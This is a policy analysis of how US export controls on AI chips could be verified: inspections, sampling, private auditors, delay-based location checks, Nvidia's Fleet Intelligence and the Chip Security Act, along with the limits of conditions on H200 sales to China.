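The inspector needs a reliable list to compare with the chips on site, and BIS may not have one. Its licence and export records show how many chips a company has received over time, not how many it still has. BIS required inventory logs under the Data Center Validated End-User scheme, which it abolished in November 2026. But a visit can be useful even without a list. For example, if a company has bought 10,000 chips and its building has room for only 1,000, the inspector has reason to investigate.

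Operators can also deceive inspectors during a visit. In a 2026 indictment, US prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. In the alleged scheme, non-working replicas with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers stood in for servers that had already left. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to check everyone's credentials, look for signs of tampering on the labels and make sure that the machines work. Their high rating for site visits is plausible only if inspectors do all this, because replicas could fool an officer who only reads the stickers.

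### Cameras and chips sent by courier

Checking by video costs less than sending inspectors but is easier to fake. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses fixed cameras in tamper-indicating housings to watch nuclear material. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a similar system for AI chips, with each camera in view of another so that anyone who interferes with one appears on the other. Each camera would also hold a cryptographic certificate to prove which device produced the footage.

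Where fixed cameras aren't practical, an employee could carry a camera through the building while an auditor gives directions. The auditor might ask the employee to open a particular rack or hold up a code. Unpredictable requests make it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video, but the auditor still sees only what the employee's camera shows.

Random return requests would let BIS check chips without visiting the site where they are kept. BIS would keep a register of serial numbers and owners, choose some chips at random and order their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Owners would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to hand the chips to an established courier such as FedEx or DHL. Staff at the post would check the chips and send them back. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation or a visit.

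The short deadline makes it difficult to retrieve a chip from another country in time. This may still be possible, since a flight from southern China to Malaysia takes only a few hours, but the smuggler would have to find one particular chip in somebody else's data centre, remove it and get it through customs twice. It might be easier to put the right serial number on a different chip, so embassy staff would need training to recognise altered labels and replicas. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

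Data centres already replace chips that fail. A study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre found that staff replaced about 0.45% a year. Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add only a small fraction to this work, and that BIS could lend owners a replacement in the meantime. The burden depends on how many chips BIS requests from each site. Sixty requests a year would hardly affect an operator with 100,000 chips, which would replace about 450 a year at the study's rate. An operator with 2,000 chips would replace only about 9, so sixty requests would be nearly seven times its usual number.

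### Checking who uses the chips

Avellar and Grunewald want exporters to investigate a high-risk buyer's parent companies, major shareholders and directors, as well as collecting the buyer's own documents. Commercial software can search company records for links to restricted firms, but it will miss any that aren't in its database.

An auditor would then check whether the exporter had done this properly. The exporter has a reason to omit a customer whose file would look bad, so BIS would compare the audit reports with licences and shipping records. If a company had received enough chips to require a report and BIS had none, an official would follow up. An auditor could also compare a customer's declared use with its business. A small biology laboratory that rented a huge amount of computing power would attract attention, but a front company could choose a business that made its demand look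 normal.

To audit a cloud provider, someone has to establish how much computing each customer received. Avellar and Grunewald would have the provider calculate this from its logs and report it twice a year, with billing records as support:

computing work = peak speed × share of peak speed used × time × number of chips

For example, 700 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed for 60 days perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The auditor could check the provider's figures against the total chip-hours it billed. The auditor could also check them against power consumption, because chips working for a customer missing from the records would still use electricity.

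Avellar and Grunewald described the law as it stood in July 2026, when the EAR did not directly regulate cloud access. They presented independent audits of data centres' customer records as a way to enforce limits that BIS might set later. The November 2026 rule set one such limit, a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, but did not require the audits.

Their formula also must change to fit the rule. A customer that runs 1,400 H100s for 30 days does the same amount of work as one that runs 700 for 60 days. But 1,400 H100s have a combined TPP of about 22 million, well over the threshold, while 700 have about 11 million. An auditor checking compliance would have to find out how many chips each customer could use at once, which a six-monthly total does not show.

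Even accurate records from one provider may not show that a customer also rents from others. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, and each operator would stay below the threshold if it had no other such customers. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about suspicious customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This would reveal the combined rentals, but the November rule adds capacity together only within a data centre or a group of linked ones.

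### How many chips an inspector has to check

An inspector doesn't need to examine every chip to find out whether many are missing. Suppose a share f of the chips on a list has gone. If the inspector picks one at random, the chance that it is still there is 1 − f. If the inspector picks n chips, the chance that all of them are there is (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore:

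1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the chips are missing and the inspector checks 60 at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The formula does not include the size of the data centre, so 60 checks work about as well for 100,000 chips as for 2,000. In a very small data centre they work slightly better, because the inspector never picks the same chip twice.

Smaller gaps take many more checks to find:

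| Share of chips missing | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

A small share can still be a lot of chips. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 1% gap is 1,000, and an inspector who checks 60 chips has only a 45% chance of finding it.

The calculation holds only if the list is complete. If an operator sells 500 chips and leaves them off the list it gives the inspector, every chip on the list will be present and the inspector will find nothing missing from the sample. The list has to come from someone else, such as the manufacturer, and BIS has to update it when chips change hands. The IAEA had a related problem in Iraq. Its early system concentrated on inspecting known facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

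Sampling also depends on the inspector being able to tell a genuine chip from a fake. If the operator has replaced 5% of the chips with replicas and the inspector recognises only one replica in five, the chance of detecting the substitution with 60 random checks falls from 95% to 45%, the same as if only 1% of the chips were missing and none had been replaced. A device attestation, a chip's cryptographic proof of its own identity, would be much harder to fake than a sticker, but the chip has to be switched on to produce one.

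Finally, the operator must not be able to predict or influence the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends inspections at random times and short notice, with random sampling during the visit. The advance notice in BIS's current procedure gives a dishonest operator time to prepare.

Inspectors also have to decide which sites to visit. Suppose there are a million chips abroad and one buyer has secretly resold all 2,000 of its chips. Only 0.2% of the total is missing, so BIS would need to check about 1,500 chips chosen at random from the million to have a 95% chance of finding that any were missing. A single visit to that buyer would show that its chips were gone. An inspection programme therefore has to reach many sites as well as sample chips within them.

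### Auditors accredited by BIS

Private companies could make most of these visits. Aarne and Grunewald (2026), in *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, propose requiring importers of certain goods to hire a private auditor accredited by BIS, which would also approve the auditor's plan for each job. The auditor would visit data centres at random, count the servers, examine a few closely and tell BIS about any signs of diversion. It could also develop cheaper methods.

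Accounting firms and inspection companies such as SGS, Bureau Veritas and TÜV could apply for accreditation. Aarne and Grunewald would also admit manufacturers and new specialist firms, and let them all compete on price. These candidates would not all be equally independent, since a chip maker that audited its own customers would have the same interest in further sales as the exporter.

BIS could require an audit as a licence condition, or exempt buyers from needing a licence if they hire an auditor. Both options are more useful now that the November 2026 rule requires licences for more countries, because BIS could attach the condition to the new licences or offer the exemption to operators that want to avoid waiting for a licence.

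Aarne and Grunewald estimate that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months, if auditors went more often to sites with more chips. That is 840 inspections a year, almost half the number of end-use checks BIS made in 2025 for all products. They put the cost at $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase price.

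These figures imply a price of about $3,000 per inspection, which seems low for a thorough visit to a large data centre. But Aarne and Grunewald call their estimate an upper bound, because competition would encourage auditors to find cheaper methods. The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact price. Even at $30,000 per visit, the programme would cost $25 per chip per year, compared with the chip price of about $50,000 that the figures imply.

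Aarne and Grunewald estimate, with "high uncertainty", that BIS would need three full-time staff for two to five months to set up the programme, and between 6 and 14 to run it. BIS would also have to give auditors secure access to confidential export filings so that they know which chips should be at a site. Finally, BIS would have to act on the auditors' reports, and its record on unfavourable checks suggests it may not always do so.

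### Consent, trade secrets and who pays the auditor

AI chips are so expensive that the cost of auditing them is a weak objection, though it might be a strong one for cheaper goods. Access is a more serious problem because BIS arranges its visits with foreign governments. A government that dislikes American officials inspecting local companies can delay or refuse the visits, as China's can.

A private auditor may get in more easily because it would enter under a contract with the data centre. The operator would have agreed to visits to get the chips, and it would risk future supplies by turning the auditor away. But local law could still forbid the auditor from sending its findings to Washington, and BIS would then have to decide whether to keep licensing exports to that country.

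Data centre operators also have legitimate secrets, including their customers' names, the layout of their buildings and how much computing each customer buys. Avellar and Grunewald classify site visits as invasive for this reason, and they would limit cloud audits to customers above a certain size in high-risk countries. An inspector can check serial numbers without seeing what the chips are computing, and a return request doesn't require anyone to enter the building. Checking how the chips are used is harder to do discreetly, because the customer records are the evidence. An operator might let an accounting firm read them under a confidentiality agreement but object to a rival manufacturer doing so.

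The most difficult objection is that if the importer chooses and pays the auditor, an auditor that finds many problems may lose business to one that finds few. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that a clothing brand's own auditors recorded more violations at its suppliers than outside auditors did. The brand's auditors worked for the suppliers' customer, whereas an export auditor would work for the company under inspection.

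Aarne and Grunewald reply that BIS would accredit the auditors and could penalise any that did not carry out their approved plans. This deals with auditors that skip visits, but does less about those that make every visit without looking very hard. BIS could also assign the auditors itself and pay them from a common fund to which all importers contribute. That would be a stronger safeguard than the one in the January 2026 rule, under which exporters choose the testing laboratories and BIS can only disqualify them.

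BIS could also inspect the auditors' work. If 5% of an auditor's reports were wrong, revisiting 60 randomly chosen sites that the auditor had cleared would give BIS about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad report, provided that its officers recognised the problem. Sixty visits is about 3% of the checks that BIS made in 2025.

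## The case for having chips prove where they are

An inspector can confirm where a chip is on the day of a visit, but someone could move it the next day. Supporters of location verification want a check that BIS can repeat as often as it likes without sending anyone to the building. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity with a device attestation, which is part of what such a check needs. A computer at a known place can request that proof over the internet and measure how long the answer takes.

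AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite positioning is unreliable for this purpose because GPS signals often cannot get through the walls of a data centre and people can fake them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early introduction to the timing method, says the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough for enforcing export controls.

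### Timing a signed reply

Researchers call the method delay-based location verification. It has four steps:

1. During manufacture, the chip maker stores a secret key in the chip. A matching public key can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. After the chip is installed, a "landmark" server at a known place sends it a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the result back.
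4. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the public key.

The signature identifies the chip. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the signed answer in advance and keep it on a computer closer to the server.

The time sets a limit on the distance. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond (ms), so in t milliseconds a signal can travel 200t km. It has to go to the chip and back, so the chip can be at most half that distance away:

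distance ≤ 100 × t km

The chip is usually much closer than this limit, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay and the chip needs time to sign. If these delays add 2 ms, the limit grows by 200 km. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest reply, since delays can only make the chip look farther away.

A fast reply shows that the chip is near the server receiving it, but a slow reply is inconclusive because whoever runs the computer can add delay, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out. An export rule would have to require a fast reply to a server near the licensed site and treat anything slower as a failure to prove the location.

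### What a server in Singapore can rule out

Suppose the Malaysian data centre from the earlier example is in Johor, the state across a narrow strait from Singapore, and the landmark server is in Singapore.

| Fastest round trip | The chip is within | Countries ruled out | Countries still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 50 km | China, Thailand | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia |
| 3 ms | 300 km | China, Thailand | Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia |
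| 10 ms | 1,000 km | China | The same three, plus Thailand and Vietnam |
| 25 ms | 2,500 km | None of these | All of these, including southern China |

The result is clearest for China. Hainan, in the country's far south, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a reply from a chip there would take almost 20 ms through fibre. A reply from a chip in Johor with a good connection should take only a few. A cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, because no signal can travel faster. A reply that takes t milliseconds would then place the chip within 150t km, so it would have to arrive within about 13 ms to rule out Hainan. The Johor chip would still pass easily.

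Telling neighbouring countries apart is much harder. Even the 0.5 ms reply could come from Singapore, Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam. A second server in Johor, 20 km from the strait, would have to receive a reply within 0.2 ms to show that the chip was on the Malaysian side, and network equipment could use up much of that time. The method works well around Kuala Lumpur, because a reply to a server there within 0.5 ms places the chip within 50 km of the city, which is all in Malaysia.

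Measurements on real chips suggest that this precision is achievable in some places. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* reports that 167 landmarks placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site. The method narrowed the location of a newer B200 to a radius of 44 km, which would identify the country for a data centre in central Malaysia but not for one beside the strait.

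### Prototypes and cost estimates

Developers have built a working version of location verification on Nvidia's H100, though Avellar and Grunewald call it rudimentary. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* says the technology has been successfully demonstrated for AI security and that companies already use it commercially. The H100 demonstration shows that existing chips can verify their location, but not how well the method would work across hundreds of thousands of chips whose owners may want it to fail.

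For wider use, chip makers would have to update the firmware (the basic software built into the chip) and set up landmark servers near the main data-centre hubs. BIS could then periodically ask exporters or owners to have their chips contact the nearest server.

Published cost estimates differ. IAPS expected a software-only system to cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald, citing the IAPS report, put firmware development alone at under $1 million and the landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even at the highest figure, a network covering a million chips would cost only $12.50 per chip a year, or 0.025% of a $50,000 purchase price.

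Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports a September finding by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre, that having chips prove where they are is the cheapest of the options under discussion in Congress. This is less obvious from the figures above, since Aarne and Grunewald estimate that a private inspection programme covering a million chips would cost $2.5 million a year. But inspections cost more as the number of sites grows, while one landmark server can test any number of nearby chips.

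In June 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that a system for having chips prove where they are was two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald, writing more than a year later, think it could be ready in about a year. Of the methods they compare, it is the only one they rate as both highly effective and not invasive.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia has built its own software for locating chips. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it in December 2025 as an optional update that would estimate a chip's location from communication delays with servers run by Nvidia. The company released the software, Fleet Intelligence, to all its data-centre customers in May 2026. According to Nvidia (2026), customers install a small program on each server to send data about the chips to Nvidia's cloud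 service. Nvidia has published the program's source code so customers can examine it.

The software was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it was unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator could decline to install it. But in November 2026 Nvidia began to require it from cloud companies in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States.

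The new requirement still leaves gaps. It does not cover a front company that buys servers without claiming to be a cloud provider. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia has not announced a start date or explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. The software runs on Hopper chips such as the H100 and H200, but it provides device attestations only for the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. Location reports from many of the chips already abroad would therefore lack the cryptographic proof the method depends on.

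Nvidia reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips. BIS approved 150,000 for Tencent alone under the January rule.

It also matters who sees the results. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer, and Nvidia describes the software as a tool customers can use to verify locations for BIS audits. If BIS has to request the data, it needs to know which operators to ask and how often.

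### Which diversions a location check would catch

Location checks would have caught the replicas in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because a replica has no secret key and cannot sign a reply. They could also cover every chip instead of a sample, and so reveal small gaps that an inspector would probably miss.

Location checks could deter people whom fines do not. The foreign broker in the earlier example would profit from lying, on average, unless the chance of getting caught was above 75%. If location checks revealed 90% of diversions and investigators proved the lie in 90% of those cases, the chance would be 81%, which is high enough to deter the broker. The shell company, whose threshold was 98%, would still profit on average.

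The checks cannot begin until someone installs the chip, switches it on and connects it to a network. Avellar and Grunewald stress that the checks would therefore miss any diversion in transit or from a warehouse. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong could not have answered a landmark server. BIS could narrow this gap by requiring every chip to send its first reply within a fixed time after shipment. A missed deadline would be the first sign that a chip had gone straight from the airport to a smuggler, though by then it might be in China.

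A chip's location also doesn't show who owns or uses it, so the method cannot enforce the November rule's limit on renting to Chinese companies. Fleet Intelligence measures how busy each chip is, but a busy chip could be training a language model or forecasting the weather. For the H200s that BIS has licensed for China, a location check could at best confirm that they were near the approved site. It would not make the conditions on military use, remote users and trained models any easier to verify.

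### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering a location requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act. The original bill, as described in CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, required advanced AI chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0 (ZDNet Korea, 2026). The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department up to one year after the bill became law to require a mechanism that allows "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been illegally diverted. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and periodic audits at the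 buyer's premises would count.

The department could therefore carry out the Act without timing any signals. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists company attestations among the permitted mechanisms, so a law meant to replace trust in signed statements could still rely on them. ZDNet Korea adds that existing security practices could qualify and that the Commerce Secretary could waive some requirements if they harmed American competitiveness. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice.

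The bill now has a good chance of becoming law. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the annual defence bill along with two other chip measures. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed, and cites sources who said the three measures had changed little. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century. If the bill becomes law this month with the one-year limit intact, the department will have until December 2027.

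Under the March wording, the requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. It does not clearly cover chips already abroad that stay where they are. A firmware update could bring many of those into the system, but their owners would need a reason to install it.

### Backdoors and kill switches

Nvidia's main public objection has been about security. In August 2025 it argued that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, and a kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia warned that hackers could exploit either. TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about whether location features could give the United States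 access to Chinese systems, and Nvidia denies that they could.

*The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that the bill explicitly forbids features such as kill switches. The passage it quotes only bars interpreting the bill as requiring a mechanism that could impair the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The government could not use the bill to demand a kill switch, but the passage does not stop a manufacturer from adding one.

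The technical reply is more convincing. A chip only has to sign a number to answer a landmark server, and it can do that without accepting commands or revealing what it is computing. Security specialists cited by TRT World agree that location checks need not weaken the chip or expose customers' data. Any new networked program could still contain mistakes, so outsiders need to be able to examine it, as they can with the program Nvidia asks customers to install.

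Beijing may be more worried about a stricter law that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the present bill, plans to propose next year. It would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect. That would come close to the remote control that Nvidia and the Chinese regulator object to, whereas the present bill would only help officials find diverted chips.

### Privacy and lost sales

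A timing check reveals little about a data centre that its licence does not already state. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to reveal even less. The chip would contact the landmark, possibly without identifying itself, work out its own position, and report only that it was in a permitted area. This requires a secure processor whose report could be trusted, so it is a proposal for future hardware. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location, including power use, temperature and how heavily customers use each chip, so the privacy objection is stronger against it than against the basic method.

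Chip makers also fear losing sales, particularly if foreign buyers come to see American chips as a security risk. But three companies that develop location technology, GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis, told congressional leaders in a June 2026 letter that they expected better verification to speed up export approvals and open new markets, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet relaying a report by NBC. The companies acknowledged that they would profit from the bill. Their argument is plausible for buyers in Malaysia, who now need licences and might get them faster if BIS could see where the chips were, but less so for buyers in China, where the government distrusts the technology.

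The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Since then the company has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, which makes it hard to argue that tracking chips is infeasible. It is still reasonable to call tracking "untested" against smugglers.

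### False alarms and false readings

Honest owners will sometimes fail the test because a chip is broken, switched off or behind a slow connection. Suppose an exporter has 100,000 chips abroad, of which smugglers have taken 500, and 1% of the rest miss a weekly check. BIS would receive 1,495 alerts, and 995 of them, about two-thirds, would be false. If the causes were temporary and unrelated from week to week, only about 10 legitimately held chips would miss two checks in a row. Chips that had permanently failed would keep missing checks, so owners would need a way to prove the failure, such as handing over the chip.

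For this reason Avellar and Grunewald would use location checks first and send inspectors only when something looks wrong. The checks would also help BIS decide where to send its few officers.

People can also falsify the readings. The distance limit holds only if the secret key is still inside the right chip and the landmark server is honest, and a well-funded smuggler might attack either. Researchers have proposed several safeguards:

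- **A central register** that ties each chip to one site, so that a reply from anywhere else stands out.
- **More landmark servers** near countries with a high risk of diversion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a way of combining their readings that still works if an attacker controls some of them.
- **Better physical protection for the key**, which would probably require new chips.
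- **Hardware fingerprints**, which identify a chip by tiny differences in how it behaves.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by fingerprints instead of stored keys, which someone with physical access to a chip might extract. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. BIS would need much more evidence before accusing an exporter based on a fingerprint.

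Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to run the landmark servers, so companies like Nvidia would be checking chips they had sold. BIS could check the companies' readings against those from a few servers of its own.

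## The case against relying on conditions that cannot be checked

Location checks and inspections could not confirm that a Chinese cloud company was obeying the ban on military users. Some people argue that such a condition gives no protection because nobody can check it, but they draw opposite conclusions. Critics of the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China would refuse the sale. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, made a similar argument about Anthropic's models and would drop the condition.

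### Why critics would refuse to sell chips to China

The day after BIS announced the January rule, the House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing on competition with China in AI. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reports that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, thought the ban on military use would be "very, very difficult, if not impossible, to enforce". Jim Costa, a California Democrat, said the ban "rings hollow" because of China's military-civil fusion strategy. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes how, under this strategy, Beijing blurs the boundaries between the defence industry, universities and private companies so that all help to modernise the armed forces.

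The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Mast, defended the rule at the hearing, citing its ban on military users and its controls on remote access. In November he published the licence records. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, called it "astonishing" that more than 30% of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military firms, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

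A company's presence on that list doesn't prove that it will share its chips with the army, but critics argue that an exporter cannot rule this out. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the national security think tank CNAS, cites research on organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese army. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership, so an exporter who screened buyers for state ownership would miss most of them. CNAS adds that four American AI developers have Pentagon contracts totalling $800 million. Large AI companies evidently tend to have military customers, which makes it harder to believe that a large Chinese one will have none.

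John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), told the Commerce Secretary that Nvidia's engineers had helped the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek train its models more efficiently. At the time, DeepSeek was on no US blacklist and no public record identified it as a military contractor. Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation planners later reportedly began to use its models. Moolenaar wanted the Commerce Department to enforce the January rule strictly, even if that ended H200 sales to China.

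Stricter enforcement also would not stop the army from benefiting from models trained on exported chips. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so the army could have downloaded them without the company's help. An exporter could truthfully certify that no military user would have access to its chips, even if the army later used a model trained on them. The January rule restricts the transfer of trained models only if the buyer rents out computing power.

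AI chips can also switch overnight from recommending videos to simulating weapons without being moved. CNAS considers it virtually impossible to keep barred users from reaching the chips through the cloud. The rule relies on Chinese cloud companies to report such users, but Chinese law requires companies to assist military and security organisations. A buyer might therefore have to break its promise to Nvidia or disobey its own government.

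If the buyer broke its promise, BIS could do little about it. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* (2026) puts the agency's leverage at "almost zero" once the chips are in China. BIS cannot switch off an H200, and the threat of refusing future sales means little to a company that has bought hundreds of thousands of chips in one order. Punishing the exporter is also hard. McGuire, who would deny China all AI chips, doubts in *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* that the Commerce Department could prove that an exporter knew a certification was false. He expects the rule to block most sales if BIS applies it faithfully and to do nothing about the risks if BIS applies it loosely.

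A careful review before the sale could make up for some of this, but reports from 2026 raise doubts about BIS's review. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) identifies the two companies whose offices reporters found empty as New Matrix and Maginfra. BIS had approved both to assemble H200s into servers for other customers. New Matrix was founded in 2025, and two of its main owners have ties to an investment firm on the Entity List. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, three people with knowledge of the matter said BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

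The buyers also commented on their own conditions. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance suggested edits, which Nvidia's top lawyer passed on to US agencies. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of them. The department said that agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with licence applicants, and it called the final conditions robust. Consultation can help officials avoid conditions that a buyer cannot meet, but a buyer has little reason to suggest ones that would expose a breach.

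### How a weak condition can do harm

McGuire still considers the conditions "preferable to unconditional exports", but he also thinks they create a false sense of security. Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that a sale benefits the United States by 10 units and misuse of the chips would harm it by 40.

| Decision | Chance of misuse | Benefit minus expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse the sale | None | 0 |
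| Sell without conditions | 50% | 10 − 20 = −10 |
| Sell with conditions, as officials expect them to work | 20% | 10 − 8 = +2 |
| Sell with conditions, as they really work | 45% | 10 − 18 = −8 |

The conditions make the sale slightly less harmful, but without them officials would have refused it and avoided the harm entirely. Someone who believes officials would have approved the sale anyway should welcome even weak conditions, while someone who believes the conditions made it acceptable to officials should object to them.

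President Trump announced the H200 sales about five weeks before BIS published its rule, so his decision did not depend on the exact terms. But he promised from the start to set conditions to protect national security, and without that promise the sales might have met more resistance in Congress.

### Visits that need Beijing's consent

BIS has officers at the US embassy in Beijing, but they need the Chinese government's permission to inspect a Chinese company. Former BIS officials say that China's commerce ministry has historically obstructed such checks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). The same ministry issues the end-user statement that a licence application generally needs for controlled goods worth more than $50,000, and a single server with eight H200s costs several times that.

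In October 2022 BIS tried to make obstruction costly. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains the policy, which has two deadlines:

1. If a company has not completed a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS adds it to the Unverified List, a public list of companies whose reliability it could not confirm.
2. If the company's government still prevents the check 60 days later, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the Entity List, which can cut off its supply of US goods.

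BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List on the day it announced the policy. China had not allowed a check for more than two years, but BIS completed over 130 there in the following year, according to a senior official's testimony reported in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS took 27 organisations off the list after confirming they were genuine, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*.

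The threat did not work on Russian companies, and BIS eventually moved every one on the Unverified List to the Entity List. The United States had already cut Russia off from much of its technology, so Russian companies had less to lose than Chinese ones.

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the number of post-shipment checks BIS approved in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, the first year of the policy, then fell to 174 in 2024. Even the 2023 figure was only about one check for every 8,000 exports. The auditors also counted 84 checks in each of 2020 and 2021, when China was supposedly allowing none. This may be because their figures include Hong Kong and checks that BIS approved but never carried out.

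Inspectors who are allowed to visit a company may still be deceived. Export Compliance Daily reports that in 2022 Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, doubted that American officers could visit a Chinese company and come away confident that nobody had doctored its books.

By 2026 some of the failures were in Washington, where the inspector general found 99 checks from the five years still open in BIS's records, including the 23 that nobody had carried out. Most of the other 76 had been done, but specialists had not rated them and sent them to a supervisor to close, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases with bad results, BIS had not put the Chinese companies on its watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency agreed to monitor its checks more closely but rejected the finding that it had not done enough to enforce the controls,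 arguing that visits are only one part of its work.

The auditors' figures end in September 2024, before BIS had licensed any H200s for China. The policy's threat of listing may also be weaker against H200 buyers than it was in 2022. BIS would have to be willing to put a company as large as Alibaba on the Entity List because Beijing had delayed a visit, and the company could have its chips long before the 120 days ended. Even a listed organisation may still be able to buy chips. Khaleej Times cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s in October 2026 although it was already on a US export blacklist.

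### Why R Street would drop the condition

After the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026, the R Street Institute argued that such controls can work only where goods pass through a physical point of control. Officials can track a chip by its serial number, assess the security of the building that houses it, and visit to see whether it is there. They cannot make comparable checks on a model that customers use over the internet. A user registers with an email address and can disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN). An American customer could also pass the model's answers to a foreigner. R Street concluded that Anthropic could comply only by shutting everyone out.

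This argument is convincing against a condition based on nationality, but less so against all controls on remote software, because the developer controls the customer's account. In this respect a remotely used model is easier to control than an exported chip, since Anthropic can close an account at any time but the US government cannot take back an H200 from Tencent.

R Street also argued that KYC duties come from banking law and don't legally apply to AI companies, but BIS already expects exporters to carry out KYC checks under its own rules. The November 2026 rule does fit R Street's main argument, because BIS dropped its control on model weights and put new limits on chips in data centres, which an inspector can visit.

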